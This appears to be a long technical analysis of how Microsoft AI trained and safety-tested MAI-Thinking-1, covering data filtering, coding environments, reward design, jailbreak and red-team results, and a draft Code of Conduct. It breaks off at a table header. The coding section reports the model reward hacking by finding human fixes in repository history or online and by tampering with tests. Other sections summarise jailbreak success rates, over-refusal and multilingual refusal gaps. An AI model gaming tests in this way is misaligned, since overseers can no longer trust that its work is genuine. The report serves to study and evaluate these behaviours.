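This training relies on correct answer keys. A wrong key makes training discourage the correct answer and reward any attempt that repeats the mistake. To find faulty keys, Microsoft AI had four models of different strengths attempt every problem several times. If the strongest model rarely agreed with the key, a judge model compared the key with that model's most consistent answer, shown in random order. The team dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer and kept it as a genuinely hard one if the judge preferred the key.

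The check is sensible, but it has two gaps. If the strongest model often makes the same mistake as the key, the problem never reaches the judge. And on a very hard problem, a popular wrong answer can look more convincing than the right one, which leads the team to discard the kind of problem it most needs. Microsoft AI doesn't report how many problems the check removed or how often the judge was right.

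The team also removed problems that closely matched questions in the benchmarks it planned to report, looking for identical text, similar wording and similar meaning.

### How the reasoning changed

Besides the 2024 AIME problem, Microsoft AI published excerpts from a weak and a stronger version of the model on two other mathematics problems. One asks how many triples of whole numbers a, b and c, each between 1 and 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. For the case where 3 divides none of the numbers, the weak version assumed that cubing merely rearranges such numbers, so that it could count solutions for a + b + c instead of a³ + b³ + c³. This is false and produces many solutions that don't exist.

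The stronger version's solution used the remainders that cubes leave when divided by 9. If a number isn't divisible by 3, its cube leaves a remainder of 1 or 8. The sum of three such cubes leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 6 or 8, so it is never a multiple of 9. It therefore can't be a multiple of 3⁷, and this case has no solutions.

The other problem involves placing black and white chips on a grid until the rules allow no more. The weak version counted an empty grid as full and never checked this. The stronger version rechecked a general argument it had made earlier by trying it on a grid with a single cell, then corrected its count.

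These excerpts do not show whether reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities or made it use existing ones more reliably. The fact about cubes is in many textbooks, so it was very probably in the base model's training data. The difference hardly matters to a customer, but it affects how far this kind of training can go. If training only improves how the model uses what it already knows, further progress will eventually require a better base model.

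### Restarting from the model's own work

Early in the project, training runs sometimes collapsed, and the model's test scores suddenly fell. Restarting from a copy saved shortly before the collapse often didn't help, because the damage to the parameters had begun many steps before the scores fell.

Microsoft AI instead used self-distillation, the same procedure that carries progress over to a new base model. It trained a fresh copy of the existing base model on about a million successful attempts from the run, then restarted reinforcement learning from there. The fresh copy learns the reasoning skill without inheriting the damaged parameters. The procedure also lets the team remove attempts that earned points by cheating. By reformatting the examples, the team was also able to switch from the written instruction it had used at the start to the model's normal chat format.

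The team ran many experiments on which attempts the new model should copy. Attempts from very early in a run made the model worse, and it needed many steps to recover. But copying only the final version's attempts also weakened results once reinforcement learning resumed, possibly because those attempts were too similar to each other. A mix from several strong versions worked best. For the same number of tokens, including more problems helped more than including more attempts at each one. Choosing attempts at random worked better than choosing the shortest.

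Training on both correct and incorrect attempts worked about as well as training on correct ones alone. This suggests that the new model mainly learns how to work through a problem, such as by setting it up, trying an approach and going back to check, and that the individual answers matter less. Microsoft AI still used only correct attempts because it had plenty of them.

Copying could make the new model forget how to use long documents, so the team mixed in some of the base model's earlier training data. To keep the model's output varied, the team used dropout, randomly switching off 15 percent of the network's internal signals during this training. Mathematics problems tend to overload a few of the experts, but strong pressure to spread the work evenly during reinforcement learning slowed the model's progress. The team therefore made that pressure 1,000 times stronger during self-distillation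 than during reinforcement learning.

Collapses became rarer as Microsoft AI improved its software and algorithms, so self-distillation was needed less often for repairs.

### Merging the three specialists

The specialist for science and mathematics had the longest of the three training runs. Microsoft AI trained the three separately so that its teams could work in parallel, then merged them by using the self-distillation procedure on examples from all three:

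| Source of examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic coding and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The average science example is about 26 times as long as the average helpfulness example, so a third of the examples make up only 2 percent of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that the number of examples was the important thing to balance, and that the small share of tokens didn't harm helpfulness or safety. Microsoft AI trained the model on the whole set four times.

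The team also selected the examples differently. For science and coding, it kept several correct attempts per problem and removed only those with badly garbled reasoning. For the helpfulness specialist, judge models also scored style and structure, because a correct answer can still be poorly organized or annoying to read.

A final, light round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced over-refusal, the model's tendency to decline requests that its own rules allow. This round included a small share of science and coding problems and kept the 128,000-token limit. Without them, the model slowly got worse at difficult reasoning. Microsoft AI's account of the merger doesn't compare the specialists' scores with the merged model's, so it is unclear how much of each specialist's ability the merged model retained.

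The specialists learned to reason first, and the merged model learned it by copying them, before this last round. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* incorrectly summarizes the process as if the merged model learned to reason in the last round.

### Shorter reasoning in the version on sale

Microsoft AI's August catalog entry describes shortened chains of thought and adaptive effort, neither of which appears in the June model card. The chains of thought could probably be shortened because the specialists had trained without a length penalty at the 128,000-token stage.

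Microsoft AI doesn't explain how it shortened the reasoning, or by how much. The simplest method would be to train on the shortest correct attempts, but in the company's self-distillation experiments this worked less well than choosing attempts at random. The company may have found a better method since, or the drop in performance may have been too small to matter.

The model's adaptive effort could come largely from the length penalty in the reward formula. During training, the software set the penalty for each problem according to how often the model solved it. A customer's prompt has no known solve rate, so the model has to estimate the difficulty from the text. That should work for requests that resemble the training problems. It may work less well for a question that looks simple but contains a trap, because the model could stop reasoning too soon. A developer can test this by mixing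 a few such questions with ordinary ones and comparing output tokens and accuracy.

The shortened reasoning also affects how to read the published test results, because Microsoft AI tested the June model on mathematics and science with up to 256,000 output tokens per answer, four times the Foundry version's limit.

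## Training for software engineering and tool use

Fixing a bug in a real program can take dozens of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Microsoft AI trained its specialist for this work with the same reinforcement learning method it used for mathematics, but each attempt was a series of actions inside a working software project rather than a single answer, and was scored mainly by running the project's tests.

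Others had already used similar training to raise an open model's success rate on one standard coding test from 11 to 39 percent, as *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports.

### One task, step by step

Each task comes in a container, a sealed package with a project's files and the software needed to run them. The files are as they were just before human programmers fixed a problem. The model gets a description of that problem and two tools.

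One tool runs commands at a command line to search files, run programs or install software. Each command starts in a fresh session, so changing folders doesn't affect the next one. The other tool is a text editor. To change a line, the model must quote the existing text exactly, including spaces, and the editor makes no change if that text appears more than once in the file.

Suppose an online shop's software has a function, `parse_price`, that turns text into numbers, and the problem description says that it reads "1,299" as 1. An attempt might go like this:

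1. The model searches the project for `parse_price` and gets a list of three files.
2. It opens the file that defines the function and sees that the code stops reading at a comma.
3. It runs the function on "1,299" to confirm the bug.
4. It edits the code to remove commas first.
5. It runs the project's existing tests, which pass.
6. It writes a short summary and doesn't request another tool.

After each action, the training software adds the output to the text so far and returns all of it to the model. The attempt ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or runs out of steps, time or room in its context window. As in the mathematics training, every token the model wrote gets the same credit, whichever step it belongs to.

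Microsoft AI published full definitions, in function-calling format, of the two tools the model used in its software engineering training. Copying them would be a sensible start for a developer building a coding agent on Foundry, because the model used no other tools in that training.

### The hidden tests

The model can run the project's existing tests, but it can't see the new or changed ones that the human programmers submitted with their fix. To decide which tests count, Microsoft AI adds those hidden tests to the project and runs the whole set twice, first on the old code and then on the fixed code. For `parse_price`, the results might be:

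| Test | Old code | Fixed code | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,299" becomes 1299 | Fails | Passes | Must turn from fail to pass |
| "12.50" becomes 12.5 | Passes | Passes | Must keep passing |
| "€15" becomes 15 | Fails | Fails | None |

The first type of test checks that the model solved the problem, and the second checks that it didn't break anything else. If the model removed all punctuation instead of only commas, "1,299" would correctly become 1299, but "12.50" would become 1250 and the attempt would fail. The model's code doesn't have to resemble the human fix as long as it passes the same tests.

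### From 102 million pull requests to 265,617 environments

Writing such tasks by hand would be slow, so Microsoft AI made them from public pull requests on GitHub. Most pull requests turned out to be unusable:

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | |
| Suitable and linked to an issue | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
| Built into a working container | 2.08 million | 43% |
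| With a usable grading signal | 745,452 | 36% |
| Verified in the training system | 265,617 | 36% |

About one in 384 pull requests was kept. Those kept come from 94,044 repositories, an average of fewer than three per repository, so no small group of famous projects dominates.

At the first stage, the team kept only pull requests that a project had accepted, that changed fewer than 15 files, and that included both code and tests. Each also had to be linked to an issue, an entry in a bug tracker that describes the problem. As a result, the model trains on contained changes in projects that have tests and keep orderly records. The rules would exclude a redesign that touches 60 files, and they would exclude most changes to how a page looks because few projects test for that automatically.

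In the next stage, a language model read each project and wrote instructions for building its container. This failed for 2.8 million pull requests, often a sign that a project depends on missing or incompatible software. The team removed another 1.3 million because no test failed before the fix and passed after it. Without such a test, a correct fix would get the same grade as no fix.

Finally, the team ran each task again in the system used for training. The tests had to fail on the unchanged code and pass on the human fix, several times each. Even a correct fix can fail there, because the system restricts network access, memory and running time. The team also removed tasks whose tests gave different results from one run to the next, since these would reward some attempts for luck. This stage removed 480,000 tasks, nearly two thirds of those that reached it.

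The pipeline can use up to 12 million language-model tokens a minute and produces about 20 environments a minute that pass grading. That is up to 600,000 tokens per usable environment, including those used on failed attempts. Microsoft AI says token capacity limits the pace more than processors or disks do.

The model probably learned from fewer than 265,617 of these tasks because, as in mathematics, training skips problems that are too easy or too hard for the current model. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that most environments are filtered out before training for reasons like this. Microsoft AI doesn't say how many of its own remained.

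### Repairing vague problems

A task with good tests can still be unfair if its description omits what the tests require. Microsoft AI found many descriptions along the lines of "fix things", where only the hidden tests showed what the programmers had wanted. If a hidden test expects the error message "Invalid price" and the description never mentions it, the model has to guess the wording, and training will penalize good solutions that word the message differently.

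The team therefore had an AI agent inspect each task's description, code and tests from inside the container. The agent scored the task on how clear the description was, how good the tests were, whether anything gave away the answer, and whether the task was feasible. It then rewrote the weak descriptions. A good rewrite would, for example, state the required error message without pointing to the line of code that needs changing. Because the agent can see the tests, its rewrites could give away too much. Microsoft AI doesn't say how often this happened or how many descriptions the agent rewrote.

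Many of the rejected tasks had working containers, which the team reused by generating new problems and tests for them. These synthetic tasks are in addition to the 265,617, and their number is not public.

### Finding or faking the answer

The model sometimes earned its reward without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. It searched a project's stored history for the human fix, looked the fix up online, or interfered with the tests. Microsoft AI caught this by having a language model monitor the attempts and people review the ones it flagged.

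The team responded by cutting off internet access or limiting it to what a task needed. It deleted each repository's history after the task's starting point but kept the earlier history, because programmers legitimately consult it. Before grading, the team also restored any test files the model had changed, and it added the hidden tests only at that stage.

These measures block the simplest ways to cheat, but Microsoft AI acknowledges that a model can still tamper with testing in ways that restoring the files doesn't fix. The company relies on continued monitoring to catch these, though monitoring can miss some of them. It gives no figures for how often the model cheated before or after the changes. A customer who lets the model edit code should run the final tests from a copy that the model can't modify.

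The model may also have memorized some of the answers. The base model's training data included GitHub pull requests, and these tasks also come from pull requests. Restricting network access can't remove what the model learned from that data. The difficulty filter helps by excluding tasks that the model solves too often, including those whose fixes it has reliably memorized, but tasks with partly memorized fixes could still get through.

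### Tool use in simulated businesses

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on office tasks that don't involve code, using simulated environments for jobs such as customer support, scheduling and inventory management. Each task has a request, a set of tools, a database in a known starting state and a grader. A single environment often has more than 50 tools to choose from.

People put together some of these environments. Language models generated over 150 others from plain-English descriptions, with 130,000 tasks, or roughly 870 per environment. For a hotel, the process might run as follows:

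1. Language models write the tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that changes its date, and fill the database with guests and rooms.
2. They choose a likely series of tool calls: find a booking, check for a free room on Friday, change the date. They then write a request that calls for this series, such as a guest asking to move a Thursday stay to Friday.
3. The software carries out the calls to check that they work, and the team removes tasks that are too similar to others.

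Starting from the calls and writing the request afterward means that each task should have at least one solution.

The grader can check the final state of the database, which in this case should show the booking on Friday. For the synthetic tasks, a language model also splits the request into parts and scores each one. Other graders reward efficiency. The model being trained scores higher if it makes independent calls at the same time, avoids repeating a call, and supplies inputs of the right type.

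In some tasks, the model gets a list of tools but shouldn't use any. For example, a guest might ask what "half board" means, which the model can answer directly. Without such examples, the model could learn to call a tool whenever one is available. On Foundry, every unnecessary round of calls adds a paid request and a longer wait, and a call that changes a record by mistake can do much more harm.

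Language models generated the 150 environments, which represent a small sample of the systems that businesses use. Real systems often have inconsistent field names and unwritten rules, so a company would need to test the model on its own tools to see whether the training carries over.

### What "8M+" environments might include

Microsoft AI says in the Foundry catalog, under coding performance, that it trained the model using "8M+ RLE environment". RLE stands for reinforcement learning environment, which Microsoft AI described at its June conference as a training gym for AIs. Eight million is about 30 times the number of verified coding environments in the technical report, and the catalog doesn't define what the figure counts. Microsoft AI gave the same figure in the June model card, so training over the summer can't explain the difference.

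The 8 million figure can't refer only to tasks from real pull requests, since just 4.87 million of those entered the building stage. Even at 20 a minute, building 8 million environments would take 278 days without a break. Synthetic coding tasks could make up the difference, but they would then outnumber the real ones by about 29 to 1.

A likelier explanation is that the figure covers every training problem with some way of scoring the answer. The published counts add up to about 5.6 million:

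| Type of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | More than 5 million |
| Verified coding environments | 265,617 |
| Competitive programming | 160,000 |
| Synthetic tool-use tasks | 130,000 |

Synthetic coding tasks and the prompts used to train helpfulness and safety could supply the remaining 2.4 million. If so, most of the "environments" are questions with an answer key, and the figure is a poor measure of how much the model practiced coding. The figure may instead count containers. Each attempt gets a new container, so 62,500 tasks with 128 attempts each would use 8 million. Microsoft has not confirmed either explanation.

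Microsoft's figures for its smaller coding models are much closer to the technical report's. The *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) gives "more than 150,000 environments" for reinforcement learning and separately lists about 2 million synthetic tasks from an earlier phase. *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* mentions "hundreds of thousands" for the next version. For MAI-Thinking-1, 265,617 is the figure to use for coding environments built from real projects, and the 8 million figure isn't useful to buyers until Microsoft defines it.

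### What changed, and what carried over

Microsoft AI published excerpts showing weaker and stronger versions of the model at work. On a task about lists of books and authors, the weaker version reviewed its own changes and declared every requirement met without running the unit tests. The stronger one ran the tests, then went back through the requirements. On a bug in a program that generates Java code, the weaker version searched nearby code by trial and error and missed a case, while the stronger one traced the fault to the part of the program that supplied the data.

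In a third comparison, the weaker version spends most of its effort matching tabs and spaces for an edit, while the stronger one reads widely before changing anything. This comparison is less convincing because the two versions were working on different projects. Microsoft chose these examples, as it did the mathematics excerpts.

The base model may affect how far such training can go. *daVinci-Dev* suggests that later training alone may not be able to teach some agentic skills, and proposes introducing them earlier. MAI-Base-1 got some of this early exposure from the saved code changes in its training data. For MAI-Code-1-Flash, which starts from the same base model, Microsoft also used its 2 million synthetic tasks before the final reinforcement learning.

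The coding and tool-use specialist also trained on science, mathematics and competitive programming problems. Microsoft AI found that these made training more stable and improved the model's coding and tool use. Practice with coding and tools neither helped nor hurt its performance on science and mathematics. The company gives no figures for either finding and doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that working out why a test failed takes the same careful reasoning as a mathematics problem, while skills specific to coding, such as searching a repository, don't help with solving equations.

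## Training and testing for safety and honesty

The third specialist model, for helpfulness and safety, trained mostly on tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as replying kindly and safely to someone in distress. Microsoft AI therefore relied heavily on other models to score this specialist's attempts, and much of the design guards against errors in those scores.

### Two ways to fail

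Microsoft AI defines safety as giving helpful answers that follow its policies. A model can fall short by complying with a request it should refuse (unsafe compliance) or by refusing one it should answer (over-refusal). Suppose one user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to get an elderly customer to reveal her password. Another says his grandmother has just received such a message, and asks how the scam works and what she should do. The model should refuse the first user and fully answer the second, so refusing every request about bank fraud would be over-refusal.

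Some requests call for a partial refusal. If a landlord asks for a letter threatening to change a tenant's locks over late rent, the model can decline to write the threat and offer a lawful reminder instead.

Microsoft AI's announcement describes answering harmful requests and refusing acceptable ones as "defects in the same reward construction", weighted by how severe the harm could be. Microsoft AI mixed borderline prompts with harmful ones because, if every safety prompt were harmful, a model could get full marks by refusing everything. It carried over some borderline prompts from earlier rounds of training and picked others from ordinary tasks that touch on sensitive subjects. The harmful prompts came from people hired or assigned to attack the model and from software that generates attacks.

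Judge models score each response on whether it breaks a policy, whether it engages with the request as much as it should, and whether its tone is right. For a message about self-harm, the right tone means acknowledging the difficulty without moralizing or repeating traumatic events back to the user.

### Why an unsafe answer gets the minimum score

Microsoft AI built a separate reward model from MAI-Base-1 and trained it on people's ratings to score general quality from 1 to 5. The reward model reads several responses together, which makes its scores easier to compare but less reliable for later responses. Microsoft AI therefore runs it once per response, putting a different response first each time, and uses only the first response's score. The reward is the probability that the response deserves a 5.

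This reward model was a poor measure of safety. In an audit, 87.8 percent of the responses that broke Microsoft's policies still scored 3 or more. A fraudulent bank message, for example, can be clear, fluent and exactly what the user asked for. A graded safety score wasn't much better, as its correlation with the pass-or-fail policy verdict was only 0.29.

Averaging the scores would let good writing make up for harm. With invented scores between 0 and 1, two responses to the scammer might compare as follows:

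| Response | Policy | Quality | Style | Average | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing scam message | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Clumsy refusal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Microsoft AI uses the policy verdict as a gate. A response that fails gets the minimum reward, whatever its other scores, and a response that passes is rewarded using the weighted mix of scores. If the scores were simply averaged, training would make the scam message more likely.

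The gate depends entirely on the judge's accuracy. If the judge passes a harmful response, that response gets its full quality score. If the judge fails a good answer to the grandson's question, training pushes the model toward over-refusal.

When training the model to follow instructions, Microsoft AI puts compliance before quality. If a user asks for fewer than 50 words and only some of the model's attempts obey, the attempts are judged only on whether they obey. Quality counts only when all the attempts follow the instruction equally well. Some training prompts contain conflicting instructions from the platform, the developer and the user, and the model has to learn whose instructions take precedence. A shop that tells the model never to reveal other customers' orders relies on this training when a user tells the model to ignore the shop's rules.

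Judge models also tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. To counter this, Microsoft AI works out an acceptable range of lengths for each prompt and penalizes responses outside it.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Microsoft AI wants the model to answer correctly when it knows the answer and hedge when it doesn't. It trained the model to do this with three kinds of questions: well-established facts, obscure facts that the model will often not know, and questions with a false premise, such as what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize (he won only one). It prepared reference answers in advance, partly by using search. A judge model then sorts each response into one of five outcomes. Microsoft AI gives the broad ranking of these outcomes but not their actual values, so the values in the last column are invented.

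| Outcome | Microsoft AI's description | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | Highest reward | +1 |
| Correct but unsure | Reduced reward | +0.6 |
| No answer | Neutral | 0 |
| Wrong but unsure | Not described | −0.3 |
| Wrong and confident | Steepest penalty | −1 |

Abstaining has to score in between. If it scored as badly as a confident error, the model would have nothing to lose by guessing. If it scored as well as a correct answer, the model could decline every question. With the example values, and p as the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected scores are

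confident answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

hedged answer: 0.6p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.3

no answer: 0

At p = 0.9, a confident answer has the highest expected score, 0.8 compared with 0.51 for hedging. At p = 0.5, hedging is best, with an expected score of 0.15. At p = 0.2, both have negative expected scores, so the model should abstain. The model therefore scores highest when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The values of p at which the best choice changes depend on the real scoring values, which also determine how cautious the finished model is.

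### Scores on public tests

Microsoft AI reports results for MAI-Thinking-1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven public tests of safety, honesty and health. It ran both models itself because developers often don't publish results for these tests, and it set Claude Sonnet 4.6 to maximum reasoning effort. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | What it measures | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
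|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Handling of requests restricted by regulations or company policies | 88 | 88 |
| CyberSecEval 4, Instruct | Avoiding insecure code when asked for a program | 63 | 62 |
| CyberSecEval 4, Autocomplete | Avoiding insecure code when completing a program | 63 | 56 |
| LongFact | Share of claims in long answers that are correct | 98 | 98 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting popular misconceptions | 88 | 88 |
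| HealthBench Professional | Replies to medical experts, by physicians' criteria | 35 | 38 |
| MedXpertQA | Specialist medical knowledge | 43 | 49 |

The honesty scores are identical, but neither TruthfulQA nor LongFact measures what the honesty reward trains. Microsoft AI used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model can pick out the true answer, not whether it admits ignorance. A model can do well on LongFact by making fewer claims. MAI-Thinking-1 got 31 percent right on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. That test would be a better indication of honesty if Microsoft AI said how many of the other 69 percent were abstentions and how many were wrong answers, which can mislead people who rely on the model for facts.

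The code scores are probably the share of programs in which an automatic check found no known security flaw. If so, the check found a flaw in more than a third of the programs. The prompts are designed to provoke such flaws, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but companies that use the model for coding should still scan the model's code.

On the health benchmarks, the model trails by 3 and 6 points. MedXpertQA has 2,450 questions with ten options each, so random guessing would score about 10. A score of 43 is well above that but still much too low for a clinician to rely on, which fits the catalog's warning against basing medical decisions on the model alone.

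### Safety against helpfulness in eight categories

Microsoft AI also built a test for both unsafe and overcautious responses. For high-sensitivity requests, it measures how often a judge rated the response's safety above 3 out of 5. For low-risk requests, it measures how often the model answered without refusing or hedging needlessly. The candidate prompts came from public benchmarks, Copilot logs and outside vendors.

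Judge models first classify each request by policy area, sensitivity, the user's likely intent and purpose, and whether the user has disguised it. If so, they work out the underlying request and evaluate that. They repeat these classifications and take a majority vote. Another judge then writes a specification of the right response, and the model's answer is scored against it. For requests that look harmless, a fixed specification penalizes any hedging.

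MAI-Thinking-1 was ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight categories, with the largest leads in weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, and elections and politics. The other five categories are hate, cyber harm, illegal content, sexual content and regulated goods. Microsoft AI counts a model as ahead if it is "above and/or to the right" on a chart of helpfulness and safety, so a model could be ahead in a category where it was more helpful but less safe. The company shows the results only as points on the chart and doesn't give the number of prompts.

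Several features of the test favor MAI-Thinking-1. The judges apply Microsoft's policies, so Claude loses points for following Anthropic's rules where they differ from Microsoft's. Microsoft AI also used its internal safety tests to decide which versions of the model could go forward. At least one weakness that human attackers found, involving self-harm, supplied material for both the training data and the safety evaluation. However, Microsoft AI gave more weight to prompts on which its own model sometimes failed, which would tend to lower that model's score relative to a rival with different weaknesses.

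A test like this is good for comparing versions of the same model, because the prompts, judges and policies stay fixed while the model changes. It is much weaker evidence for ranking two companies' models. The results reasonably suggest that MAI-Thinking-1 is in the same range as Sonnet 4.6, but a lead in five of eight categories could easily change under another company's policies.

To go forward, a version had to meet a threshold on a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted version. To set the threshold, Microsoft AI plots recent versions' safety against over-refusal and quality, and finds the point where further safety gains start to raise over-refusal and lower quality too much. It sets the threshold relative to that trade-off rather than at an absolute level, which keeps the requirement achievable. Passing therefore shows that a version was safe by the standards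 of Microsoft AI's recent work, but is little evidence that it was safe enough for a given use.

### About 9,500 attempts to get around the rules

Microsoft AI separately tested the model with about 9,500 jailbreaks (adversarial prompts), which it created from 2,500 harmful scenarios. Some use simple disguises, some combine techniques, and others adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded, so lower is better.

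| Model | Simple | Combined | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4 | 17.6 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | 17.4 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 32.3 |

Microsoft AI calls its model comparable with the two Claude models, which is fair. MAI-Thinking-1 isn't the best in any column, and it does slightly worse than the others on combined techniques. The rivals' results include any safety filters their providers run around the models. Microsoft AI's note on the chart suggests that it tested its own model without such a filter. If so, the comparison understates how well the model itself resists.

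All four models fail often against a determined attacker. If each adaptive attempt had an independent 26.8 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 79 percent of the time. Real attempts at the same goal aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Developers should still assume that someone will eventually get past the model's refusals.

### What the red teams found

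In red-teaming, people act as attackers to look for failures that fixed tests miss. Microsoft AI's own red team, made up of safety researchers and outside annotators, ran fifteen rounds during the model's development and worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas. In each scenario, a tester had 5 to 10 turns of conversation to reach a goal.

The same few patterns of attack kept working for different testers and on different versions of the model. Microsoft AI took this to mean that it should train against the patterns and not just the individual prompts. Between the first measurements and the final candidate, the success rate in the top-priority areas fell by about 22 percent overall. For individual areas, it reports these reductions:

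| Area | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | about 44% |
| Hate and fairness | about 43% |
| Child safety | about 30% |
| Mental health | about 20% |

These are relative reductions, and Microsoft AI doesn't give the starting rates. A 22 percent reduction could be a drop from 50 percent to 39 percent or from 10 percent to 7.8 percent. Three of the four areas improved by more than the overall figure, so either mental health accounts for a large share of the attacks or some unlisted areas improved less.

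Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside vendors did further testing. Microsoft AI calls this testing independent, though the AI Red Team is part of Microsoft, in a separate division from the one that built the model. The testers focused on automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English, and found two main weaknesses. The first was that automated attacks that refine themselves against the model worked too well. Microsoft AI ran similar attacks, trained the model on the failures, and reports a large improvement. The second was that, in several less widely spoken languages, the model produced content that it reliably refused to produce in English. More training data in those languages closed much of the gap, but Microsoft AI says other less widely spoken languages still need work.

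The internal red team worked mainly in English and did not test the model's use of tools. The lack of tool testing is a large omission because Microsoft sells the model for coding and function calling, where a failure can change files or records as well as produce bad text.

### No published assessment of dangerous capabilities

Microsoft AI's lead in the weapons category comes from refusal tests, which measure whether a model declines to help with, say, a biological weapon. Roughly a quarter of adaptive jailbreaks succeed, so dangerous-capability assessments, which measure how much the model could help if it didn't decline, matter too.

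Microsoft has published no assessment of dangerous capabilities for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI says structured evaluations of these capabilities were out of scope for the release, and gives no reason.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for handling risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. Microsoft says it models how each high-risk capability it tracks could lead to harm, and uses the result to guide red-teaming and evaluation. In its earlier voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised that outside experts would red-team any "new and highly capable" models it trained itself before release, including for dangerous capabilities. It also promised to share summaries with "key stakeholders", which may not include the public.

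Outside vendors red-teamed MAI-Thinking-1, so Microsoft appears to have kept part of the 2023 promise. Whether it kept the rest depends on whether the model counts as highly capable and whether Microsoft did testing it hasn't disclosed. MAI-Thinking-1 is weaker in science than Claude Opus 4.6, which customers could already buy, so it may well add little risk. Microsoft doesn't make this argument, though, and test results would make it more convincing.

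Microsoft also has not published tests for misalignment, meaning whether the model deceives its overseers, sabotages work or evades control to reach a goal. The honesty tests check the model's claims about the world, not its reports about its own actions, so a coding agent could score 98 on LongFact and still claim to have run tests that it skipped. The closest published evidence is the reward hacking in the coding environments, where the model took shortcuts when its rewards allowed them.

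### Humanist Superintelligence

Microsoft AI presents the balance between safety and helpfulness as part of a philosophy it calls Humanist Superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Microsoft AI says the "humanist" version should serve people and organizations without replacing them, and that its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control". It also uses this philosophy to argue against over-refusal, on the grounds that a model that refuses legitimate requests isn't serving people.

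Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* summarizes an essay, written before MAI-Thinking-1, in which Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to superintelligence and proposed explicit constraints, oversight and defined areas of use. His first examples were a personal companion, help for doctors, and scientific research in fields such as clean energy. At the Build conference in June, he called putting humanity first the "core philosophy" behind Microsoft's work on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*.

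Applied to MAI-Thinking-1, the phrase mostly describes Microsoft's intentions. A concrete result of those intentions is the reward for not over-refusing. Microsoft's published material on the model's training doesn't describe a reward for accepting correction or shutdown.

### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft proposed more specific rules on 14 September 2026, when it opened a public consultation with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft Code of Conduct for MAI models is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

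Microsoft's draft rules require its models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the models also may not hide their reasoning. The draft also sets out a chain of command, extending an idea from MAI-Thinking-1's training on conflicting instructions.

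Another rule applies the logic of the gated reward to actions by treating any violation of the Code as a failure of the task. If an agent finishes moving a database by switching off a security check it was told to leave alone, it has failed, even if the database works.

The rule about reasoning concerns what a model hides from the people who oversee it. It doesn't require Microsoft to show the reasoning to customers, who get it only in encrypted form on Foundry.

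Microsoft's draft Code states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models. Reuters contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. Microsoft's position is simpler to apply, but training can't make it true. If a model trained on the Code denies being conscious, the denial will be evidence of little besides its training.

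The Code does not govern MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use the Code to train models after the six-week consultation, and Revell reports that it is meant for development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had been working on the draft for five or six months, so some of the same thinking may have influenced the model, but the Code is not a reliable description of how MAI-Thinking-1 behaves.

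Microsoft's code of conduct won't cover everything on Foundry in the future either. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds the models Microsoft builds, not the ones it hosts. A company that switches an application from a later MAI model to Claude or GPT would also switch to another developer's rules, while still paying Microsoft.

The draft left some questions open, including how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. The consultation came after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident Suleyman called "a warning shot". In the days before the draft appeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also renewed their calls to pace AI development.

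In an interview with Herrera (2026) about the Code, published as *Microsoft AI chief*, Suleyman called on AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He also listed obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral party and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. A company can still test its own model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, which Microsoft has yet to do for MAI-Thinking-1.

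## Benchmark scores and comparisons by human raters

Before the June announcement, Microsoft AI tested MAI-Thinking-1 for safety, honesty and health, ran it on 18 public benchmarks, and had paid raters compare its answers with those of two Claude models. The results are still the main evidence of how capable the model is.

### What the main tests ask

Eight of the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and coding:

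| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
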